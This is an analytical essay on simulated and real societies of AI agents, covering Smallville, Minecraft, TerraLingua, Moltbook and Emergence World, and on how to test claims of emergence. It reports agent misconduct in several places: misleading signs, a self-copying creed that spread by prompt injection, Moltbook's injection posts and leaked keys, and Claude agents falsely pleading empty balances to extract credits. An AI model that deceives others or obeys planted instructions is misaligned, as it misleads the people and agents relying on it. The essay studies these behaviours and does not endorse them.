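Szeider's agents each had a memory but met no other agents. When many agents share a world, they can see, remember and respond to what the others do, and over many encounters the group may settle into roles and customs. The underlying models in the experiments below don't change while the agents run, so a group can keep what it has learned only in the agents' memories and the world around them.

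### Choosing what to remember

An agent that runs for days records far more than fits in a prompt, so its software has to choose which memories to show the model. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, scored every memory as follows:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of simulated hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a score from 1 to 10 that a language model gives each new memory, with brushing one's teeth near the bottom and a break-up near the top. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the agent's current situation. To calculate it, the software turns the memory and a description of the situation into lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The software then rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and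 the highest becomes 1. It adds the three measures and puts the memories with the highest totals into the prompt.

Suppose an agent called Isabella is looking for someone to help with a party and has only three memories. In this invented example, the arrows show the rescaling:

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
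| Maria likes decorating | 10 | 0.951 → 0.79 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.29 |
| A close friend moved away | 48 | 0.786 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 1.29 |

The memory of Maria ranks first, so Isabella will probably ask her. The friend's departure gets 0 for recency only because it is the oldest of the three memories. If Isabella also had an unremarkable memory from a month ago, that 0 would rise to 0.78, and the departure's total would be 2.07, not far behind Maria's 2.45. Retrieving a memory also makes it count as recent again, so a person or habit that comes up often stays easy to recall.

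Park and colleagues' agents also drew general conclusions from their memories, a step called reflection. When the importance scores of recent events totalled more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software prompted the model for questions that the agent's latest 100 memories could answer. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question, prompted the model for conclusions, and stored these as new memories with links to the evidence. Reflection changed whom an agent called Klaus chose to spend an hour with, from Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew, to Maria, who shared his interest in research.

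One hundred people ranked the agents' interview answers by how believable they were. The full system came first, and the version without reflection came second. A version with no access to memories came last, below paid workers who wrote answers in the agents' place.

### Two days in Smallville

The study's main simulation ran 25 of these agents for two simulated days in Smallville, a small town with homes, shops, a café and a college. The agents used GPT-3.5, and the run took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

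Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography that gave it a job and some acquaintances. The researchers also gave Sam a plan to run for mayor and Isabella a plan to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café from 5 to 7 p.m. No other agent knew of either plan at the start. After two days, 8 of the 25 agents knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 knew about the party, counting Sam and Isabella themselves. For every agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in which it had heard the news.

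They also measured how many agents knew of each other, using the density of the network:

η = 2E / (V(V − 1))

Network density, the share of possible pairs in which each agent knew of the other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of 300 pairs to 222. This is a generous measure of relationships, since agents only had to know of each other. Agents invented 6 of their 453 answers about whom they knew.

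Isabella spent the day before the party inviting guests and decorating the café. Maria, whose biography mentioned a crush on Klaus, helped her and invited him. Five of the twelve invited agents came. Of the seven who didn't, three mentioned other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Agents therefore spread news more readily than they acted on it. In one retrieval failure, Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election at the party but was not sure that there was a party.

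Park and colleagues removed memory and reflection only for the interviews after the two-day simulation, because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare. The study therefore does not show which parts of the software the group needed, and a town of agents without reflection might have spread the news just as well.

Some of the agreement between agents may have come from politeness. Other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to the party, and Isabella rarely refused, although neither suited her character. She later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, caused this behavior. The agents were worse at picking up local customs. Some walked into an occupied one-person bathroom in the college dormitory because they assumed it had room for several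 people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do.

### Roles, taxes and a religion in Minecraft

Keeping track of other agents can also help a group divide its work. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) studied this in Minecraft with software that ran ten modules at once. These included memory, speech and a social awareness module that tracked what other agents seemed to want and feel. A central module made the main decisions so that an agent's words would match its actions. Otherwise, an agent might promise a neighbour a pickaxe and then go exploring instead.

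In the experiment on roles, 30 agents spent 20 minutes in a village near farmland, a forest and a cave full of ore. They all had the same personality and the same goal, to survive together and create an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent chose a smaller goal after reading summaries of what the others were doing. GPT-4o later inferred the agents' roles from these goals and found farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths. Most agents kept their roles, and their actions matched them; for example, farmers gathered seeds and guards made fences. Without the social module, the agents chose similar goals and their roles did not last.

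This comparison is good evidence that agents divided the work by watching one another, but the designers had encouraged this. They prompted agents for a goal that served the village and gave every agent a preference for working alone. When the team asked for a military village, some agents became strategists, and in an artistic village some became curators. The shared goal therefore strongly influenced which jobs existed, though the agents settled who did them.

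A second experiment tested whether agents would follow a law and change it. Twenty-five agents lived under a constitution that required them to put 20 per cent of their possessions in a community chest regularly. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxes, and another managed the vote. No guards or police enforced the law, yet the agents paid about 20 per cent on average. They then gave their opinions, which the manager turned into amendments, and everyone voted. In one run with campaigners against taxes, the tax rate fell to between 5 and 10 per cent and payments fell to 9 per cent. Payments rose when the campaigners supported taxes.

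In the most useful test, the constitution stayed fixed whatever the agents said about it, and their payments did not change. So the campaigners had changed what the agents paid by changing the written law, rather than by persuading them to ignore it. The designers supplied the tax, the voting procedure and the campaigners, so the experiment shows that agents can operate such a system but not that they would invent one. The experiment ran four times for each combination of law and campaign.

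The largest run that Ahn and colleagues analysed had 500 agents in six towns and the surrounding countryside. They also tried more than 1,000 agents, but this overloaded the server and some agents stopped responding at times. Topics of conversation varied by town, with environmental themes in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. But this was a single run, so the differences between towns could have come from their randomly generated inhabitants.

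Twenty agents in one town began as priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, with personalities that made them eager to convert others. The team counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled. These counts show that the vocabulary spread, but they are weak evidence of belief, because an agent that complained about the Spaghetti Monster would count as a convert, and converts could never lose that status.

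### How a custom forms and how a minority can change it

Groups can also agree on a custom without priests or a vote. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery et al., 2024) bases its predictions about language models on the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. Each agent uses its memory of past rounds to guess what its next partner will say, and doesn't need to see the whole group.

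A simplified version shows why agreement spreads. Suppose there are two words, A and B. In each round, every agent meets five random partners and then adopts the word that most of them used. If a share s of the group says B, the share in the next round is

s′ = c + (1 − c)(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

The second bracket is the probability that at least three of the five partners say B, and c is the share of committed agents, who always say B. With no committed agents, B's share grows from 52 per cent to 54, 57, 63, 73, 88 and then 98 per cent. The group ends up with one word even though the two were equally good and the initial lead was small.

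Suppose that everyone says A until a committed minority starts saying B. If the minority is 15 per cent of the group, B stalls just below 20 per cent. If it is 20 per cent, B passes half the group in the eighth round and reaches 99 per cent in the eleventh. The tipping point is about 16.5 per cent, but it depends on how many past partners the agents remember. If they copied only their last partner, any committed minority would win eventually. If they remembered a very large number, the minority would have to be nearly half the group.

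Research on people also gives a range of thresholds. Ashery and colleagues cite controlled experiments that support a threshold of 25 per cent. Outside the laboratory, estimates run from 0.3 per cent for some changes in language and society to between 30 and 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership. A single figure for language-model agents would be just as doubtful, since operators can set the length of the agents' memories.

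### Texts that outlive their authors

A custom that exists only in agents' memories and conversations can disappear when those agents do. An artifact, an object or text that an agent leaves in the world and others can find later, can outlast that agent. *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world where agents die, which makes this difference easy to study.

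Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each sees only the squares around it, can send messages to agents in view, and keeps a short note to itself from one step to the next. Agents use one unit of energy per step and regain energy by eating, stealing from others or accepting gifts. They die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps. An agent can use energy to produce a child, which inherits its personality traits with small random changes. Runs last up to 3,000 steps, so a population has to replace itself many times to reach the end.

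The artifacts are pieces of text. Agents can read one by standing on its square. They can also edit it, carry it away, give it to someone or destroy it. According to the standard prompt, agents have "no set goal" and may explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight or do anything else they like.

One agent left path markers to find its way around, and others later used them to navigate and find food. Several agents wrote survival guides that drew on earlier guides. Another text assigned roles by personality, sending curious agents into unknown areas and giving worriers responsibility for safety. In one run, a dispute lasted longer than any agent could live. It began with an artifact from step 2,603 that ordered everyone to report to a certain square. Manifestos for independence appeared over the next hundred steps, and at step 2,790 a new text threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration.

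Agents could also use artifacts to mislead each other. One put up a sign saying that food was scarce in the south, and its reasoning shows that it wanted to keep others away. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes several farewell messages, including one from an agent that gave away 10 units of energy as its "final act". The company treats these as attempts to leave a legacy. A simpler explanation would be that the software tells each agent at every step how much time it has left, and language models are trained on text that includes many examples of last words.

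Some artifacts resembled institutions without fully functioning as them. One, a text called the Energy Sharing Hub, was written as if it could transfer 10 units of energy to anyone who activated it. It couldn't, because artifacts in this world have no physical effects, and agents can share energy only by giving it to one another. The hub might still have encouraged agents to give energy, but the text alone doesn't show that it did.

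### Removing one condition at a time

TerraLingua ran each version of its world five times, so its results are easier to interpret than those from a single run. Claude models then read the logs, labelled the agents' behaviour and traced which artifacts had influenced later ones. A chain of influence is the longest line of descent from one artifact to another.

| Version | Change from the standard version | Average duration in steps | Artifacts per agent | Average longest chain |
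|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| No motivation | Prompt gives only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Creative | Prompt urges agents to create | 108 | 9.62 | – |
| Inert | Agents cannot see artifacts after making them | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| Long memory | Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| Abundance | Long memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |

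Cutting the passage about free choice from the standard prompt barely changed how long populations lasted, but it reduced artifacts per agent by more than half. The passage also tells agents that there are "artifact effects" to discover, which gives them a reason to experiment. Much of the writing in the standard version therefore depended on these few sentences. Agents given the creative prompt wrote a great deal but neglected food and hardly reproduced, so most populations ended around the time the first generation would have died of old age.

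The inert version, in which agents couldn't read what others had left, is the best test of whether artifacts serve as collective memory. Chains of influence were much shorter in this version, and the observers found less division of labour. Agents stole energy more often and helped one another less. Customs still appeared and spread through messages. The observers labelled more norms per group than in any other version, although *TerraLingua* suggests that these norms were less durable.

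However, the inert populations also survived longest, about a third longer than the standard version. The researchers attribute this to each agent having less to read. Shared records did not help the populations in this experiment survive, and may have been a distraction. Agents in the inert populations could not read one another's artifacts, so the chains of 51 must come from agents' notes about their own work, from messages, or from mistakes by the models that traced the influences. Some of the links in the other versions probably have the same origins.

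*TerraLingua*'s results for memory only partly support its conclusion that culture grows when agents move their memories into the world, not when they receive longer histories. Agents with long memories wrote less, and their populations collapsed sooner. But they also produced the longest chains, averaging 200, in less than half the time. By that measure, a longer memory helped agents build on earlier work while their population survived.

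The version with abundant food showed more aggression and territorial behaviour between groups than any other, with agents taking energy from those who entered their area. It changed both the food supply and the agents' memory, so it is best compared with the long-memory version, which had scarce food but lasted nearly twice as long. With five runs of each, the difference could be partly due to chance, but it does not support the idea that hunger alone ended these populations.

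When each artifact required 10 units of energy, agents formed fewer groups, four on average, and about 5 per cent of agents belonged to more than one. The team thinks this requirement encouraged cooperation across groups. Removing the personality traits didn't change the average complexity of the texts, which suggests agents didn't need different personalities to write elaborate records.

Agents mostly read the work of their own group. On average, about 41 per cent of a group's members read a given artifact from their own group, compared with 6 per cent of outsiders. Part of this gap comes from the method, because agents must stand on an artifact's square to read it, and the software grouped agents partly by which ones met or exchanged artifacts.

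Most artifacts scored 0 for novelty on a scale up to 5, and in the standard version only about 0.2 per cent scored above 4.2. Even a high score can mean little. For example, "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 because it was among the first texts in its world.

### The public world

In late July 2026, Cognizant opened a TerraLingua world to the public, and people can add their own agents. The only detailed account of its first week is the company's own *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026). It describes one world with no comparison runs and picks out the most striking stories, so it is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

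The longest story began with a mock scripture that Cognizant planted, which had six commandments about getting language models to rank web pages highly. Only eight agents read the original. Over later generations, agents copied and rewrote it into more than 2,550 numbered practices, until a faction calling itself the Destroyers erased 98.6 per cent of them. One surviving text contains instructions to be truthful, show one's work and respect consent. Cognizant says that nobody designed these behaviours, which may be true of the later versions, but the company chose the original's subject and religious form.

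Another family of agents wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations and adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS". Its founder had a name but no personality instructions. A different family set breeding quotas, which other agents opposed with manifestos and a written agreement on consent. An agent named bad_troll stole energy from a newcomer and left a boastful message, but the theft may mostly reflect the name it was given.

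One creed included an instruction for every agent who read it to copy it into everything the agent wrote. It spread to 587 artifacts by 128 agents in seven families. Like the parasites in Tierra, the creed needed others to copy it. Any group that keeps shared records is vulnerable to this, because an agent that reads a text for information may also follow the instructions in it.

The public world can't show whether any of these movements would happen again. Cognizant could test this by starting several copies from the same saved state, including the scripture in only some of them, and closing them all to new arrivals.

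## Telling emergent behaviour from imitation and human direction

The religious movement in TerraLingua's public world grew from a text that the company running the experiment had planted, as the company disclosed. On a platform where thousands of people run their own agents, outsiders usually can't tell whether an owner told an agent to write a post that looks like the start of a new custom.

### A definition that a claim can fail

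Emergent behaviour is a pattern that arises from interaction and that the designers did not specify. A claim of emergence can therefore fail in two ways. Someone may have asked for the pattern, or the pattern may not depend on the agents affecting one another. A researcher can measure that dependence as

E = P(B | interaction) − P(B | no interaction)

where B is the behaviour and each P is the share of runs in which it appears, with the same models, prompts and tools. The runs without interaction need as many agents as the others, because 25 isolated agents have 25 chances to think of a religion.

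In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) define a narrower concept, AI socialization, as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, "beyond intrinsic semantic drift or exogenous variation". The quoted phrase excludes changes the agent would have made anyway and changes caused by outside events. But a group can have an emergent pattern even if none of its members changes, just as a traffic jam can form without any driver learning to drive differently.

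Behaviour that looks emergent can have three other causes, all of which could result in exactly the same post. An owner may tell an agent to found a religion. The software may indirectly encourage agents to found one, for example by giving them a command for creating communities and a prompt to discuss life as an agent. Or the model may reproduce a familiar story, such as the one about machines turning on their makers.

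Behaviour that draws on training material can still be emergent. In the naming game, language models know all the words from training, but the word the group settles on depends on who meets whom. If agents would have told a story from training just as often alone, it only looks emergent.

### What happened on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a forum where AI agents could post, comment and vote while people watched. An owner signed up an agent by telling it to read an instruction file. The agent then registered with Moltbook's server, and the owner confirmed the account by email and with a post on X.

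Agents typically ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer and wakes the agent on a schedule, called a heartbeat. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that the agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and worked through it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Owners could also write files that set their agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes. An agent posting with nobody at the keyboard could therefore still be following its owner's instructions.

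Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* reported that Moltbook had more than 152,000 agents within days, and described a manifesto that called humans "failures" and proposed their "total purge". Other agents proposed a language that only agents would use. In a post quoted in Storyboard18's *Moltbook explained*, one owner wrote that an agent had "built a religion while i slept". The religion, Crustafarianism, has a theme of crustaceans and moulting.

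On 31 January, Moltbook went offline after researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read its database. The database exposed access keys for about 1.5 million agents and showed that roughly 17,000 human accounts were behind the claimed population, or about 88 agents per account. The site returned on 3 February. Meta bought it on 10 March, and its founders joined Meta's AI research division, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026).

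By October, Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents, but only 214,000 had a verified owner. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, sampled 24,538 posts from the platform's whole history. The share of sampled posts written by the ten most active accounts rose from 6 per cent in the early days to 52 per cent from June to September. Posts about consciousness fell from 5.4 to 1.1 per cent, while posts about building agents rose from 15.7 to 27.6 per cent.

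### Separating schedules from people

Ning Li of Tsinghua University, in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), tried to identify human direction from the timing of posts. The study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents in Moltbook's first two weeks. For each account with at least five posts, it calculates the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

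Ning Li classifies accounts by the coefficient of variation (CoV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the gaps between their posts. An account counts as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it is above 1. Gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours give a CoV of about 0.02, while gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 15 hours have the same average but give about 1.6. Of the accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3 per cent were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Only a small minority of accounts could be classified, because 82 per cent of all authors had posted fewer than five times.

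The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent can choose not to post when it wakes. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random quarter of those occasions would have a CoV of about √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, well above the limit. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous. If its owner also switched the computer off at night, its timing would look even more human.

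Ning Li relies on the shutdown to validate the method but gives two incompatible explanations of what followed it. In one passage, Li says human-influenced agents returned first, citing the irregular timing of 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours. In another, Li says scheduled agents resumed before people did, and uses this to explain why 47.9 per cent of accounts over the first few days were autonomous. The two figures cover different periods, so both could be right. Moltbook had also reset every agent's access, so a scheduled agent should have needed its owner's help to return. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

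The study also traces six widely shared themes to the first account that posted about them:

| Theme | Timing of first account | Share before shutdown | Share after | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.5 |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.9 |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | – | – | 2.5 |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.2 |
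| "My human" | Not classified | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.9 |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.6 |

Ning Li concludes that people drove most of these themes, since none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But few accounts counted as autonomous, so even if timing had nothing to do with who started a theme, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that none of the four classified accounts was autonomous.

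The declines are also weak evidence, because fashions fade even without a shutdown. Use of "my human" fell almost fourfold, but the study attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". The size of the fashions is also uncertain. Exame found references to Crustafarianism in 16.7 per cent of its early posts, over 30 times the share in the table, probably because it searched for different words.

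There is better evidence that people organised some of the activity. Four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of the comments in the study's initial sample, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. *When Agents Talk* also documents people getting around the platform's agent verification to run spam campaigns.

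However, timing can't reveal standing instructions. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners. One had told his agent to focus on the affordability of food, then widened its scope to finance when its replies became repetitive. Another didn't much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned karma, the platform's points, without being flagged as spam. Of 53 other owners surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's setup. These agents were more distinctive than most, so their owners may have been unusually involved.

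An owner's influence is also hard to rule out from public information. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) examines whether agents resemble their owners, and separately tests 5,322 agent-owner pairs in which the agent had no public biography. But such an agent may still have detailed instructions in private files on its owner's computer.

### Whether the agents influenced one another

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents learned from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the successful ones in meaning:

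NP = [d(next, low) − d(current, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(current, high)]

The distance in meaning between the averages of two sets of posts is d. If an agent's distance from its successful posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and its distance from its unsuccessful posts rises from 0.30 to 0.33, then NP is 0.08. The researchers then shuffled the scores among the same ten posts and recalculated NP. The real and shuffled results were both centred on zero and overlapped almost completely.

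They also compared up to 20 of an agent's posts from before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its writing moved no closer to that post than to random same-day posts it had not commented on. They call this "interaction without influence".

Averages like these could miss a borrowed phrase or a small group of agents that did respond. The result may also depend on what agents could remember. Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents, but Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a minimal routine with no memory between sessions. An agent that starts each session without its old scores can't learn from them, though the same model might if its software saved them.

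*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that agents respond strongly to social rewards and adopt the norms of their communities. Both studies could be right if agents changed how often they posted, or copied a community's format, without changing what they wrote about. In that case, it would be misleading to say that the agents had no influence on one another.

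In the longest study, Lai and colleagues analysed 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents over nearly five months. They measured how much each author's posts and comments differed from one another within a week. The average distance was 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for Reddit users, while two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. The agents' average fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. Agents also grew slightly more like one another, though the evidence for this is weaker. This narrowing doesn't have to come from social influence, since an agent that keeps following the same instructions might repeat itself just as much alone.

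Most exchanges were shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads. In 85.6 per cent of conversations, no reply received a further reply. The median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds. A classifier found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6 per cent of cases. Some of the flatness may come from the data collection, which retrieved only part of the deeper threads except on 7,243 heavily discussed posts.

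Every study estimates that reciprocity, the share of interactions that the other agent returned, is low. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 3.3 per cent, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms, and Ning Li reports 1.09 per cent. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites a figure of 4.1 per cent from *Agents in the Wild* (2026), but notes that replies on Moltbook are sometimes substantial. Cognizant contrasts the short-lived conversations on Moltbook with the lasting artifacts in TerraLingua.

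*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that more than 4 million posts on Moltbook show statistical patterns also seen on human forums. For example, a few posts become very popular while many get little attention. A feed that displays popular posts more prominently can produce the same imbalance, so this pattern doesn't show that agents learn from one another.

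### Six tests for emergence

The most useful test is a control in which agents cannot interact. Szeider's experiment provides a rough one for talk about consciousness, since his solitary agents often theorised about their own nature. Similar posts on Moltbook therefore need no social explanation. For Crustafarianism, researchers could run one set of agents with a shared feed and another in which each agent reads a recording of the feed from an earlier run. The second set would have as much to read, but its agents could not influence one another. The recording would have to omit the religion, since agents could otherwise copy it from there.

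Repeated runs would show whether the difference was more than luck. Suppose a religion appears in 7 of 10 runs with a live feed and 1 of 10 with a recording. If interaction made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the live feed would occur about 1 per cent of the time. Moltbook ran only once. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) preserves 78 days of its public activity, so other researchers can repeat an analysis, but they would need a new set of agents to repeat the events.

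Memory is easier to manipulate. Li, Li and Zhou shuffled the record of votes afterwards, and an experimenter could shuffle agents' notes while the agents are running. If two apparently friendly agents still seek each other out after every note about their meetings is erased, they may simply have a subject in common or appear close together in the feed. If they do so only when the notes are intact, their shared history probably matters.

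Rewording the prompt can reveal behaviour that depends on a suggestion in it. Moltbook did this unintentionally when it changed its instruction files, and Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes from 41 archived copies. New limits on posting had an immediate effect, but agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a more controlled approach, in which researchers placed their own agents on Moltbook, gave them all the same checklist and varied their prompts. The checklist told agents to reply to comments, so the replies could not count as emergent.

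Researchers can also remove tools. For example, they could remove the command for creating communities and see whether Crustafarians still gathered in ordinary threads. If they did, the command was not necessary for the religion. Some evidence suggests that many of Moltbook's communities existed mainly because agents had this command. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5 per cent of the communities covered every topic in roughly equal proportions. In Exame's recent sample, 80 per cent of posts were in the general community, although the platform listed more than 33,000 communities.

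Ning Li treats the absurd humour of Crustafarianism's founding post as a mark of human writing, but language models can write absurd humour too. The name also resembles Pastafarianism, the parody religion in Project Sid. A fairer test would mix posts that owners dictated with posts that agents wrote unprompted, remove the names and times, and ask blind raters to sort them, which would guard against the researcher's own expectations. If the raters did no better than chance, we could not infer from style who was responsible. Ning Li had no posts of known origin for such a test. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not verify that its accounts were non-human and that it had no comparable human posts.

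### When imitation has real effects

Even if these tests showed that the purge manifesto only repeated a familiar story about machines, one could argue that this matters less than sceptics think, because once an agent can act, an imitated action has the same effects as any other. If an agent deletes its owner's files while playing a rebellious machine, the files are lost whether the idea came from another agent, a prompt or a novel.

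This is a good reply, and Moltbook's agents did have access to things that mattered. Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts that exposed access keys and login tokens, along with 12,470 Ethereum addresses, 3,529 of which had confirmed transactions. The transactions show that the wallets were in use, but not that agents moved the money. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* contains 9,247 posts with prompt injection, which is text meant to make an agent follow someone else's commands. An agent that obeys may reveal a key even if it has no motive of its own.

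The reply therefore supports judging an agent's permissions by what it could do with them, and taking precautions before anyone knows why it behaves as it does. It does not support claims that the agents believed in Crustafarianism, hated people or invented either idea as a society, or show how often such behaviour would appear elsewhere. If owners requested the manifestos, their number on Moltbook is poor evidence of what agents would write without being asked.

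The cause also matters for preventing a repeat. Moltbook can edit a suggestion in its checklist, but that won't stop an owner from asking an agent for a manifesto. Separating the agents would help if they were provoking one another, but not if each would have written the same thing alone.

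## Behaviour over weeks and the influence of other agents

In 2026 Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, ran five copies of a simulated town, each with the same ten characters, and changed only the language models behind them. Nobody can make this comparison on Moltbook, because it can't be rerun with a different set of agents. The runs were planned to last 15 days, long enough to look for two effects that might not appear in a short test.

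Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts over a long run, without an instruction to change. A population effect is a difference in how an agent acts that depends on who else is in its world. They call for different comparisons:

drift = rate(late in the run) − rate(early in the run)

population effect = rate(among neighbours A) − rate(among neighbours B)

Drift and population effects can both be measured by the rate of a behaviour, such as the share of an agent's actions that are thefts. To measure drift, researchers can follow one agent's rate over time. To measure a population effect, they can keep the model and the role the same and change the neighbours, for example by moving an agent from a population in which every agent runs on the same model to a mixed one. Either effect can occur without the other, as when an agent steals from the first day because its neighbours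 do, or when an agent with no neighbours slowly becomes more repetitive.

### The town and its residents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 locations, New York's current weather, live news and internet access. Each resident has a role with a long-term aim. Kade, the risk researcher, takes gambles that others avoid, and Lovely, the community anchor, organises events and preserves the town's history. The prompt also gives every agent the ultimate goal of living, exploring, thriving and finding fulfilment, so the agents have duties but no victory condition.

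Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when its energy runs out. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Agents start with three credits and earn more by presenting their achievements to their peers, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give one another credits or steal them. New laws need 70 per cent approval, and a vote can permanently remove an agent.

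The agents have more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, publishing and voting. Some tools work only in certain places. For example, agents can do research only in the library. The prompt and the tool descriptions label punching, stealing and arson as crimes, but the software will carry them out if an agent asks.

The models don't change during a run, so any drift must come from the surroundings or the prompt, which the software rebuilds every turn from the agent's memories, relationships and current needs. The prompt also includes the agent's "soul", a list of core beliefs that takes priority over everything else there. The agent writes this list itself, so it can add to its own instructions.

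The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. Each ran all ten residents of one world. In the fifth world, Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two residents each, and Grok and Gemini ran three each.

### Five outcomes

The crime figures below count punches, thefts and arsons that succeeded. They come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's shorter account of the study. Most of the other figures come from the paper.

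| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes on proposals | Votes in favour | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332, on 58 proposals | 98% | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | A moderate number | 55–85% | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | The most of any world | About 55% | 12 |
| Grok | 0 of 10, after about 4 days | 183 | Few | 55–85% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, within 7 days | 2 | None | – | 0 |

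The Gemini and Grok agents committed crimes at similar rates. Ten Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. Ten Grok agents committed 183 in about four days, which is also about 4.6, or somewhat more if some of them died early. Every Gemini agent survived and every Grok agent died, so the crime rate alone can't explain the difference. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes and still starved. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) reports that they discussed plans for cooperation but didn't carry them out.

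Akkil and colleagues argue that the worlds settled into a few distinct types rather than spreading along a scale. But they gave each of the five worlds its own label, so the labels provide no evidence of clustering. They also didn't apply the labels consistently. They define "collapse" as fewer than half of the original agents still operating before the 15 days are over. By that definition three worlds collapsed, including the mixed one, but they gave only the Grok world that label. They classified the GPT-5-mini world as "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires an intact population.

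### Deception in the world without crime

The team had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions that the agents took in the five worlds and flag any that seemed dishonest. It then checked each flagged action against records such as the credit ledger.

In most of the confirmed deceptions, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. An honest mistake is unlikely in most of these cases, because the prompt states the agent's balance at the start of every turn. The Claude world had 18 such deceptions, not counting 11 flagged actions from two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would respond.

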